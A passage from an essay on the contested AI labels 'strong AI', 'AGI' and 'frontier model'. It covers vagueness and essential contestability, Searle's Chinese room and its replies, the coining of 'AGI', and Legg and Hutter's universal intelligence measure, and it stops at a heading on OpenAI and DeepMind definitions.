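# Frontier model, AGI and strong AI: contested labels and the missing measure of the frontier

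## The three labels and the ways a word can be contested

Philosophers, researchers, companies and legislators use the terms "strong AI", "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and "frontier model" to distinguish advanced AI systems from others, but none of the three has a definition that all its users accept. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI systems.

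"Strong AI" is the oldest of the three labels. The philosopher John Searle used it in 1980 for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer has a mind and understands. Later writers used it for a machine that performs at human level across tasks. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a critique of the assumptions behind talk of AGI, counts Searle's phrase as part of that talk. The dispute over the label is mostly philosophical, about whether a machine could understand anything at all. A reader who sees the term in a headline may easily take it for a claim about performance.

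AGI means, roughly, a machine with broad ability at or above the human level. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has made it a stated aim. Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that whoever defines AGI also determines when someone can announce that it has arrived, and that this timing can move company valuations, trigger or delay regulation, and decide who is entitled to what under a contract. A reader's comment under *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a guide for AI policy writers, quotes Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who helped popularise the term, regretting the company's attachment to it. He said that GPT-3, an early model, was already general, but nobody felt comfortable calling it AGI because people also wanted human-level competence.

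A "frontier model" is a model among the most advanced of its time. The label is the newest of the three and the one most tied to law. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and the British government made "frontier AI" the focus of its 2023 AI Safety Summit. Some statutes now place duties on the developers of frontier models, so whether a law applies to a company can depend on whether its model counts as one.

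### Models, compute, benchmarks and harnesses

Nearly all these systems are foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. During training, data is run through the model and its internal numbers, called parameters, are repeatedly adjusted. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb for estimating it is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would therefore need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training compute doesn't measure how able the model is, which has to be tested separately.

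Such a test is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) break a benchmark into a task and a metric that together stand for a phenomenon. In the GSM8K benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the right one.

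A model takes a test inside a harness, the software that sets its tools, memory and number of attempts, and the harness can affect its score enormously. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games that come without instructions, all of which people can solve. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting scored 62.7% in a plain harness, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. At the same setting, it scored 98.6% in a harness that preserved its reasoning between moves and condensed long sessions. Its best score in that harness was 99.9%, at a lower setting. OpenAI had already reported the effect with an earlier model in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Most headlines missed it and compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol,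 although the two figures came from different harnesses. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admits that its own earlier coverage made this comparison and gives the fair one as 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a huge jump. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score, since one shows how models compare under identical conditions and the other shows what a model can do with the harness its maker designed for it.

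### Five kinds of dispute

People can keep disagreeing over a word for quite different reasons, and the cure depends on the reason.

The easiest case is ambiguity. "Bat" means a flying animal or a thing for hitting balls, and two people arguing about whether bats have wings need only say which they mean. Vagueness is harder. "Bald" has one relevant meaning but no sharp boundary, so some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not, and counting hairs won't settle whether they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes the two by what a speaker is free to do. Someone who says "child" can explain that she meant "young person" rather than "offspring" and stay within ordinary English. She can't make "child" literally mean anyone under eighteen just by intending it. She can adopt that cut-off for a special purpose, but this departs from ordinary usage.

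The same entry also gives a way to tell the two apart, based on whether new information should make a speaker less confident in a claim. Someone who asserts that all bachelors are men loses no confidence on learning that "bachelor" can also mean a male seal, because the second meaning doesn't affect the claim. Someone who asserts that Martha is a woman should become a little less confident on learning that Martha is younger than she looks and is a borderline case.

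Other words keep one meaning while what they refer to changes. "The tallest building in the world" referred to the Empire State Building in 1950 and refers to the Burj Khalifa now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) treats the word "I" in a similar way: it refers to whoever is speaking, but nobody thinks it has a separate meaning for each speaker. Adding the date resolves this kind of problem but not others. "Tall", for example, still has borderline cases when said of an eighteenth-century Frenchman.

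People apply other words using a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the thing they care about. A doctor may judge obesity by dividing weight by the square of height, which can classify a muscular athlete as obese. A proxy that works at first can also become less useful over time. In the 1990s, American export rules defined a "high-performance computer" by a speed threshold that began at 195 million theoretical operations per second. As chips improved, officials had to revise the threshold six times within a decade, as the Institute for Law & AI recounts, while the rules became less and less effective at keeping computing power from adversaries.

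None of these remedies settles the last kind of dispute. Two critics may agree on the date and on every fact about a urinal in a gallery, and each may know exactly what the other means, yet they may still disagree about whether it is art.

### Is "intelligence" essentially contested?

The British philosopher W. B. Gallie named this last kind in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956). He started from people who argue about art, democracy and the Christian tradition, and who keep arguing after someone has shown them that they use the word for different purposes. He thought these disputes were genuine, since respectable arguments and evidence sustain them even though no argument can resolve them.

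He illustrated the idea with an imaginary sport, something like skittles, that has no points or judges. The champions are the side that plays the game best. One team bowls for speed, another for direction, and others for height or spin, though every throw needs a little of each. Each team's supporters call their own side "the champions" and try to persuade the others to support it and accept its standard of good play.

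From this example Gallie drew seven conditions:

1. The concept is appraisive: to apply it is to credit something with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement is internally complex, although people value it as a whole.
3. People can describe it in rival ways that rank its parts differently, and no ranking is absurd from the start.
4. The concept is open: changing circumstances can alter what counts as the achievement, and nobody can predict how.
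5. Each party knows that others contest its use and has some grasp of their criteria.
6. All the rival uses derive from an original exemplar whose authority every party accepts.
7. It is plausible that the competition between uses sustains or develops the exemplar's achievement in the best way possible.

Gallie defined an essentially contested concept by the first five conditions. He added the sixth and seventh to answer the objection that people who dispute such a concept may have confused several ideas and only imagine they are arguing about the same one. He conceded that without these two conditions, nothing distinguishes an essentially contested concept from a "radically confused" one.

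According to Pennanen's *The Dual Character of Essentially Contested Concepts*, most commentators have dropped at least one of the theory's conditions. A basic worry also remains that two parties who apply different criteria may not share a concept at all. Evnine (2014), in *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism*, treats the exemplar as the key to the theory, although other interpreters play that condition down. That seems right, at least for present purposes, because a common exemplar would keep the disputing parties on one subject.

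"Intelligence" fits the first five conditions quite well, and Aguilera Briones makes roughly this case. The word expresses praise. It covers memory, reasoning, speed of learning and more, and people rank these differently. New machines keep changing what people require before they call something intelligent, and the rival camps know each other's criteria and argue against them. He leaves undecided whether the camps share an exemplar.

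The human mind is the obvious candidate. OpenAI has described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", and ARC Prize defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The two weigh human abilities differently, which Gallie's theory allows, but both accept people as the standard. Not everyone does. *Unsocial Intelligence* traces the lack of an agreed definition to conflicting values, and treats the choice of which forms of intelligence are worth building as a political and social question. Someone who holds that view has no reason to let human performance on a set of tests settle what intelligence is. It is even less clear that AGI meets condition seven. Competing tests may well advance research, but it doesn't follow that the dispute over the word does, and Gallie doubted whether even "democracy" met this condition.

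If the last two conditions fail, the dispute over AGI is more likely to be confusion, and Aguilera Briones himself supplies some evidence for this. He compares three prominent definitions of AGI, based on breadth and depth of performance, a battery of psychological tests, and efficiency in learning new skills, and concludes that they are "three quantities" and not three estimates of the same one. If he is right, much of the dispute is ambiguity that three separate names would clear up. Separate names wouldn't settle who gets to keep the name "AGI", though. People fight over that because the word is praise, so Gallie's first condition explains a lot even if his full theory doesn't apply.

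### Reporting a meaning, choosing one, and testing for it

A definition can report how people use a word or assign it a meaning for a particular purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) calls the first kind descriptive and the second stipulative. A dictionary entry for "adult" is descriptive, while a cinema's notice that "adult" means anyone over fourteen is stipulative. If a dictionary's definition counted fifteen-year-olds as adults, it would be a good objection that most people call them children, but the same objection wouldn't apply to the cinema's notice. *Definitions* also describes a hybrid that Rudolf Carnap named explication, which keeps some central uses of a word and makes a fresh choice about the rest. An explication succeeds if it serves its purpose, even where it departs from ordinary usage.

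Most serious definitions of AGI are best read as explications, but their proponents seldom present them that way. Aguilera Briones complains that they look like descriptions but are stipulations that depend on unstated choices. For example, "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and how much time and help each side gets. The same system can pass or fail depending on those choices.

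The meanings stipulated in a statute determine what it covers, but they don't always hold. The Institute for Law & AI notes that courts in many countries read legal terms by their ordinary meaning, so a rule that refers to "advanced AI" or "frontier AI" may not cover the systems that specialists had in mind.

Even after someone has settled on a definition, a given test may not measure the thing defined. Psychologists call the question of whether it does construct validity, an idea they developed for traits such as personality that nobody can observe directly. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores are evidence for a claim about the trait. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a school mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to handle. A model's score on those problems wouldn't predict how well it copes with large numbers,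 which language models struggle with.

With 29 expert reviewers, Bean and colleagues examined 445 benchmarks for language models from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the articles defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. These figures depend on judgement, and two reviewers coding the same article agreed only moderately well, but the gaps are too wide to be explained by reviewer disagreement. The figures also don't cover benchmarks published since. AGI tests face an extra difficulty because they can be valid only under a particular definition of AGI, so people who reject that definition can dismiss the score.

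### Which trouble each label has

The main problem with "strong AI" is ambiguity. Searle used it for a thesis about understanding, while others later used it for a claim about performance, and evidence for one need not be evidence for the other. Someone who denies that computers understand anything can keep that view even though other people use the phrase to mean high performance. When it refers to performance, the label has the same problems as "AGI".

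The term "AGI" is contested in nearly all of these ways. It is ambiguous between rival quantities, it is vague about how broad and how good a system must be, and people use benchmarks that may not be valid to judge whether a system qualifies. It may also be essentially contested, though the case for that is incomplete.

"Frontier model" is hard to apply, even though it looks like the simplest of the three labels. Like "the tallest building", it depends on the date, but models have no agreed measure equivalent to height. Even with the date fixed, it is unclear how far behind the leader a model can fall and still count. Some authors also use the label for models with dangerous capabilities, and *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* observes that a future model could meet that description after newer ones had left it well behind. Where legislators use training compute to draw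 the line, they rely on a proxy that may become outdated, as the export rules of the 1990s did.

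## Strong AI, from a claim about minds to a claim about performance

In the late 1970s, Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. People infer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, though that detail isn't in the story. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they held a "script", a store of people's background knowledge about restaurants. Some researchers concluded that the programs understood the stories.

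Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, separated two views of AI. According to weak AI, the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind because it lets researchers state and test their hypotheses more precisely. According to strong AI, "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind". Searle took the strong view to imply that a machine running one of Schank's programs literally understands the story it is given, and that the program explains how people understand stories. He had no objection to weak AI, and he added in a note that Schank wasn't necessarily committed to strong AI.

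Weak and strong AI in this sense are two views that someone could take of the same program, rather than two kinds of system. The views are compatible, because a program that really understood stories would still be useful to a psychologist.

### The Chinese room

Searle argues against strong AI with a thought experiment in which he is locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing, which he can't read. He then receives a second batch, along with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first by their shapes. A third batch arrives with rules that tell him which shapes to hand back. The people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and they call the rules a program, but he doesn't know this. He gets so good at following the rules, and they get so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He answers questions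 about English stories equally well, but he understands those stories and has no idea what the Chinese ones are about.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* condenses this to two premises and a conclusion:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system running it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
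3. Therefore strong AI is false.

The logic is fine, since a single counterexample refutes a claim about "any system". What matters is whether the man in the room really is one. In 1984 Searle gave a more general argument, which depends on the difference between syntax (the form of symbols and the rules for handling them) and semantics (what they mean):

1. Programs are purely syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, so they have semantics.
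3. Syntax by itself is not enough for semantics.
4. Therefore programs by themselves are not enough for minds.

The room is there to support the claim that syntax isn't enough for semantics.

Searle denied only that anything could think solely because it ran the right program, which is a narrower conclusion than people often take it to be. He thought it obvious that a machine could think, because "we are precisely such machines". He also thought that an artificial copy of the human nervous system could think, and perhaps something with a quite different chemistry. He set no limit on what programs can do. He assumed a program whose answers are perfect, so higher test scores don't refute his argument.

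The critics Searle discussed accept this setting. Supporters of the systems reply grant that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but say he is only one part, like a computer's processor, and that the whole system of man, rules, notes and stored symbols does understand. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything, do the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the entire system but still wouldn't know which symbol meant hamburger.

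Critics responded that memorising the program might put a second mind in Searle's head. The philosopher David Cole imagines someone outside asking, in Chinese, questions such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers wouldn't describe Searle or draw on his memories and opinions. Cole argues that if running the program creates any understanding, it belongs to someone other than Searle, so Searle's own ignorance isn't evidence that there is none. Searle had anticipated a version of this objection. He replied that the only reason to believe in the extra mind is that the answers are right, and that whether right answers are enough is the question in dispute. He is correct that Cole's point doesn't establish that a second mind exists, but he set out to show that there isn't one, and his ignorance of Chinese doesn't show that.

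The robot reply is to put the computer in a robot with a camera and arms, so that it can connect the word "hamburger" with hamburgers. Searle imagined himself inside the robot, doing the computer's job. The camera's signals reach him as more symbols, and the symbols he hands back move the arms, but he doesn't know either of these things and so learns nothing about hamburgers. He also pointed out that the reply implicitly gives up strong AI, because it adds causal relations with the outside world to the manipulation of symbols. The philosopher Jerry Fodor agreed with this last point in 1980, but objected that Searle had shown only that a little man in the middle is the wrong connection between symbols and the world, not that every connection would fail.

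Both sides in these exchanges assume that the room would answer harder questions, so nobody suggests asking any. They disagree about whether anything there understands the answers.

### How the phrase came to mean human-level performance

By August 2005, the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil was using the phrase differently. In a *Forbes* essay excerpted in The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005), he defined "strong" AI as machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence, without mentioning whether the machine would have a mind. He thought that matching all the regions of the brain would take about 10 quadrillion calculations a second, a hundred times what IBM's Blue Gene/L computer then managed, and that this much computing power would cost $1,000 by around 2020. In his view, the remaining controversy was over the algorithms.

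Kurzweil contrasted strong AI with "narrow" AI. *Advanced Human Intelligence* (Treder, 2005) quotes a passage that defines narrow AI as machine intelligence that equals or exceeds human intelligence for specific tasks, such as diagnosing heart disease or landing an aeroplane. Kurzweil's two kinds of AI therefore differ in how much of human ability they cover, whereas Searle's distinction had nothing to do with breadth.

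Kurzweil had a reason not to separate the two questions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in 2002 that a system with the apparent capacity to understand Chinese "would have to, indeed, understand Chinese". On that view, a machine with the full range of human intelligence also has a mind, so "strong AI" can refer to both. Someone who uses the term without sharing that view may assume an answer to Searle's question without noticing.

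University teaching material shows both senses in use. *CS4480 Intro*, a 2009 set of slides from California State University, Stanislaus, explains strong AI much as Searle did, as the claim that machines that act intelligently are actually thinking. It explains weak AI as the claim that machines could act as if they were intelligent, whereas for Searle weak AI was a view about the computer as a research tool. The 2019 lecture notes from an AI course at Simon Fraser University define both terms purely by performance, with strong AI as a system that can do everything a human can and weak AI as one that can do something at least as well as a human can.

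By this last definition, weak AI is what Kurzweil called narrow AI. The two terms probably merged because once "strong" means having all human abilities, "weak" comes to mean having only a few, especially as the word already sounds like a description of ability. Searle's weak AI did not imply limited ability, since a researcher can use a very capable program as a tool.

Two sets of course notes are not enough to date the change for the whole field, and the older sense remained in use after Kurzweil's essay. Wikipedia's article *Artificial general intelligence* gives "strong AI" as another name for AGI, but adds that some academic sources reserve the term for sentient or conscious programs. Aalto University's introductory course text, *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, says that people sometimes use "weak" and "strong" loosely to mean "narrow" and "general", and that Searle was asking a different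 question.

### Two incompatible uses from 2025

Researchers still disagree about whether strong AI and AGI are the same thing. In *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) call AGI "fundamentally different from Strong AI". In their account, AGI is about broad ability to solve difficult problems, while strong AI would also be conscious and sentient, with intrinsic mental states and subjective experiences, including beliefs, hopes, emotions and morality.

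This is close to Searle's thesis but isn't quite the same. Mumuni and Mumuni treat strong AI as a kind of system that someone might build, and it would qualify no matter how it came to have experiences. Searle was concerned with whether running a program would be enough to produce them. Mumuni and Mumuni also have trouble keeping AGI and strong AI separate. They include "a degree of self-awareness" among the abilities of AGI, and later they call the capacity for subjective experience essential for general intelligence. If that's right, nobody could build AGI without also building much of what they call strong AI.

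Rehak (2025) makes no such separation in the conference paper *AI Narrative Breakdown*. He describes AGI, "sometimes called strong AI", as truly capable of autonomous learning and abstract thinking, with creativity, motivation, consciousness and emotions. His other category is narrow AI, "sometimes also called weak AI", which is useful only in the specific area it was built for. He says all existing systems, including large language models, undoubtedly belong in this second category.

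Rehak's examples of narrow AI are a program that controls the cooling of a data centre but can't put together a music playlist, and a chess program that can't generate images. He also counts language models as narrow, which is odd because one model can translate, summarise and write code. He accepts that people can apply such models in all kinds of contexts, but he denies that this makes them general-purpose in any meaningful way, and he argues that they have no understanding or knowledge. Even if he is right about that, a lack of understanding doesn't make a system narrow. Since he requires both breadth and consciousness for AGI and has only one other category, he would have to classify an extremely broad system with no inner life as narrow AI.

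*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) mentions "strong AI" among the concepts that people dispute because they have different social goals. That may well explain some arguments over which human abilities matter, but it doesn't explain the difference between Rehak and the Mumunis, who would use "strong AI" for different things even if they agreed on every social goal.

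### A mindless office worker and a conscious mouse

Suppose a company builds a system that does every office job as well as a good employee but understands nothing. By Kurzweil's definition, it is strong AI or very close to it. By the Simon Fraser definition, it probably isn't, because it may be unable to do other things people do, such as fix a roof or calm a crying baby. So even people who use "strong AI" to describe performance have to say which kind of performance they mean.

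The system does not support strong AI in Searle's sense. It would be a Chinese room on the scale of a company, although a believer in strong AI could still say that a different program would have produced understanding. By the Stanislaus slides' definition, it would be a success for weak AI because it acts as if it were intelligent. Mumuni and Mumuni could call it AGI but not strong AI, at least if they dropped the requirement of subjective experience. Rehak would have to call it weak AI. One writer could therefore call the system strong AI and another call it weak AI even if they agreed on all the facts about it.

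Many philosophers would not accept that a system could do every office job and understand nothing. Such a system is impossible if Kurzweil is right that anything that appears able to understand really can. The description isn't obviously contradictory, but it assumes that a system can perform without understanding, which is what Searle was trying to prove.

The opposite case is a conscious machine with the abilities of a mouse. It can find food, avoid danger and learn its way around, but it can't read, talk or do accounts. Nobody who uses "strong AI" to mean human-level performance would apply the phrase to this machine. "Narrow AI" doesn't fit well either, because the machine can handle many different problems.

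Whether the mouse refutes Searle's thesis depends on how it came to be conscious. If running a certain program was enough, and the same program would have produced the same experience on any hardware, then something very like strong AI is true and Searle was wrong. He would be wrong even though the machine has no language, because he defined strong AI as covering understanding "and other cognitive states". But if its makers built artificial neurons with the same causal powers as real ones, and those powers rather than the program made it conscious, Searle could accept that the machine is conscious and still reject strong AI.

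Understanding and consciousness may also occur separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone could hold that a program creates understanding without consciousness, or that a robot could have a dog's consciousness, beliefs and desires without understanding any language. Searle later put his conclusion in terms of consciousness, but according to the same entry, his original argument doesn't directly support that step.

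Ability could still matter to the question if intelligence requires a minimum amount of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* asks whether insects think at all, and suggests that apparent intelligence may have to reach some threshold to be real. A mouse might then fall short. That would be a reason to deny that the mouse is intelligent, but it's hard to see why it would be a reason to deny that it feels anything.

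### What evidence would bear on each claim

The performance claim is easier to investigate. A company can give the office system the same work, information and time as its staff and compare the results. People will argue about whether the sample of tasks was fair and how many mistakes are too many, but better testing can narrow these disagreements.

No benchmark can settle Searle's claim, because a benchmark scores only outputs. An examiner who tested the man in the room in English and in Chinese would give him the same mark in both, even though he understands only English. Harder questions wouldn't help, because the thought experiment allows rules for those too. Searle's everyday example was a computer that types "4" when asked what 2 plus 2 equals, but has no idea that "4" means four.

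Asking the system whether it understands is no better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that when questioned in 2024, ChatGPT said it understood English words, but also agreed that Searle's argument applied to it and said it lacked genuine comprehension. The entry suggests that developers may fix this inconsistency. Consistent answers would be hardly more informative, though, as long as a model can learn from human writing how people talk about understanding.

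Searle thought that the relevant evidence was how a system produces its behaviour. If he met a robot that behaved just like a person, he would assume that it had a mind, but he would drop the assumption if he learned that a formal program accounted for everything it did. Similarly, he thought people credit dogs with mental states because they can't make sense of a dog's behaviour otherwise, and because dogs are made of much the same stuff as people. But he never identified which causal powers of the brain matter. He called it an empirical question whether other materials could have them, like whether something other than chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. A botanist can test for photosynthesis by measuring the sugar it produces, but Searle gave no comparable way to test an artificial brain, or a visitor from another planet, for understanding.

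Several critics asked Searle how anyone knows that other people understand, if not from their behaviour. He answered that he was asking what people attribute to each other when they attribute understanding, not how they know it is there. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't solve the problem of evidence. It also has the awkward consequence that, if beings with and without real understanding behave identically, natural selection could never have favoured the ones that had it.

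Functionalists, the main opponents of Searle's conclusion, hold that a mental state is defined by its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes in turn, and not by the material that plays the role. This is different from judging minds by test scores, though people easily confuse the two. The philosopher Georges Rey, who defends functionalism against Searle, says that it concerns how a system does things, and he doesn't credit every machine that passes a conversation test with thought. His minimal mind perceives, draws inferences, makes decisions based on its goals and its picture of the world, and translates language into its own internal representations. To find out whether a system does all this, researchers would need to examine how it works, with benchmarks as one source of evidence.

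Functionalists answer the claim that syntax isn't enough for semantics by arguing that a running program is more than syntax. David Chalmers makes the point with a parody: recipes are syntactic, syntax isn't sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe can't be sufficient for making a cake. A program does nothing until a computer runs it, and running it is a complicated physical process. Searle had already replied in his 1980 paper that the physical details can't be what matters to strong AI, since the same program could run on water pipes. The underlying disagreement is whether the right organisation would produce a mind in any material that could sustain it. Functionalists think it would, while Searle finds it absurd that water pipes could understand Chinese.

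Intuition may be a poor guide here, even though the idea does sound absurd. Paul and Patricia Churchland compare Searle to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. Another thought experiment prompts the opposite intuition. Surgeons replace a man's neurons one at a time with artificial ones that respond exactly as the originals did, so his behaviour never changes. Anyone who thinks he ends up understanding nothing has to explain when he stopped understanding and why that replacement made the difference.

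The AI researchers Herbert Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt proposed in 2002 to split the strong AI thesis in two. "Logical strong AI" is the thesis that any program that passes the Turing test, by getting people to take it for a human in typed conversation, must understand. They conceded that Searle had refuted it. "Empirical strong AI" is the thesis that someone could program a computer that convincingly meets the ordinary criteria for understanding, and they considered the evidence for it overwhelming. They even thought it was easier to establish understanding in a machine than in a person, because researchers can see exactly how the machine works. That reasoning was more plausible for the programs they discussed than for a large language model, whose output can surprise its builders.

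Simon and Eisenstadt also said that nobody can settle the matter without a definition of "understand" that supplies a test. Searle would reject any definition based on behaviour alone as changing the subject. But behaviour may be all that matters to a company deciding whether to use the office system, since the work gets done whether or not the system understands it.

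## The origin of artificial general intelligence and its rival definitions

Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought this too edgy because narrow AI is real AI too, as he explained in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He emailed his friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel felt that it lacked pizazz, but it was the best suggestion he got, and Springer published the book under that title in 2005.

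Kurzweil's term "strong AI" already existed, but Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?* gives two reasons for avoiding it. Its opposite was "weak AI", which seemed a needlessly insulting name for systems like IBM's Deep Blue, which played excellent chess. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for Searle's thesis. Goertzel describes this as the view that we should assume a mind in anything that behaves as if it has one, which is looser than the claim about programs that Searle attacked. The term "AGI" also recalled the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure.

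A few years later, Goertzel learned that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used the term in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. METR's *AGI*, a short briefing from an organisation that tests AI systems, reproduces Gubrud's definition. He meant AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. Gubrud was writing about security, so it makes sense that he cared about which people a machine could replace. His comparison with the brain's complexity is odder, because it would exclude a fairly simple program that could run a factory and command a fleet. The later definitions leave it out.

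Goertzel pointed out that no real system is totally general, since each is better at some problems than others, and that nobody has a totally clear idea of what "intelligence" means. Most of the later definitions are attempts to specify what "general" and "intelligence" mean.

### Legg and Hutter: reward across all environments

Legg himself made one of the first attempts at a definition. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) reduced well-known definitions of human intelligence to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then expressed it mathematically.

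In Legg and Hutter's set-up, each time an agent acts, the environment sends back an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent gets a reward if it correctly guesses how many heads will come up. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess. Legg and Hutter used rewards because they couldn't assume that a machine would understand instructions, any more than a dog would.

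The agent's score is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and chooses the next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after a given history.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
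- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of that environment. Every extra bit of program halves it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

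There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave simple ones more weight to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next. A complicated polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an IQ test.

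The formula sensibly gives Deep Blue a low score. Deep Blue can only play chess, and chess contributes little to the total because its rules take a fairly long program to describe. Legg and Hutter argue that Deep Blue would score lower than a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards after which observations. The basic program is hopeless at chess, but it can learn simple patterns in almost any environment.

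The formula doesn't refer to people, so it ranks systems without setting a threshold for AGI. Legg and Hutter weren't sure how well a person would score, and they wondered whether some learning algorithms might do better, since much of the human brain specialises in handling information from human senses.

Legg and Hutter's definition isn't a test either, because no program can compute K for every environment. One could sample environments and average the results, but Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test this way is not straightforward. Legg and Hutter defended their choice by comparing intelligence with randomness. No one can check a sequence of digits for every possible pattern, but if mathematicians defined "random" as passing a particular list of checks, someone could construct a patterned sequence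 that passed them all. Legg and Hutter preferred to keep the strong definition and improve the tests. AI benchmarks have a similar weakness, because developers can train models towards them.

The most serious objection is that the measure depends on the choice of reference machine. A program that is short on one computer may be longer on another, though by no more than a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes the second computer emulate the first. This difference is harmless for many purposes, but here K is in an exponent, so a difference of 10 bits can multiply an environment's weight by 1,024.

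A toy example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose the only environments are a maze and a card game. On one machine, the maze takes 10 bits to describe and the card game takes 12, so the maze has a weight of 4 relative to the card game's 1. Agent A expects a reward of 0.9 in the maze and 0.1 in the card game, while agent B expects 0.5 in each. A scores 4 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 3.7 and B scores 2.5. On a second machine, the maze takes 12 bits and the card game takes 10, so the weights swap. A now scores 0.9 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.3 and B still scores 2.5, so B ranks as more intelligent even though neither agent has changed.

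Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that rankings could change in this way, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines as long as the reference machine was simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved how large the effect can be in the general case. They took an arbitrary computable policy and constructed an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. They then chose a reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight. On that machine, the policy scores as close to the maximum as one likes, even if the policy is to do nothing. A similar construction can push the score of AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine, almost to zero on another.

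Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural, but no one has found a good way to say which machines are reasonable to choose. Requiring a machine to be easy to translate into some standard machine doesn't solve the problem, since someone still has to choose the standard. Hutter worked on both papers, so the criticism is largely a concession about his own earlier work. Legg and Hutter had wanted a single unbiased scale for machines of every kind, but the proof shows that their formula, at least in this form, doesn't provide one. The formula also can't determine which of two closely matched systems is more intelligent. The rough picture, in which Deep Blue isn't generally intelligent because it can do only one thing, still mostly holds.

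Other critics object to the weights themselves. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. It is hard to see why simplicity should decide how much a task matters, since the formula then counts guessing coin tosses for far more than diagnosing patients.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, cites their formula to support the idea that intelligence lies on a continuum, but states that the formula should not be taken literally. The report instead defines AGI as a system that performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks.

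### OpenAI and DeepMind: human work and human percentiles

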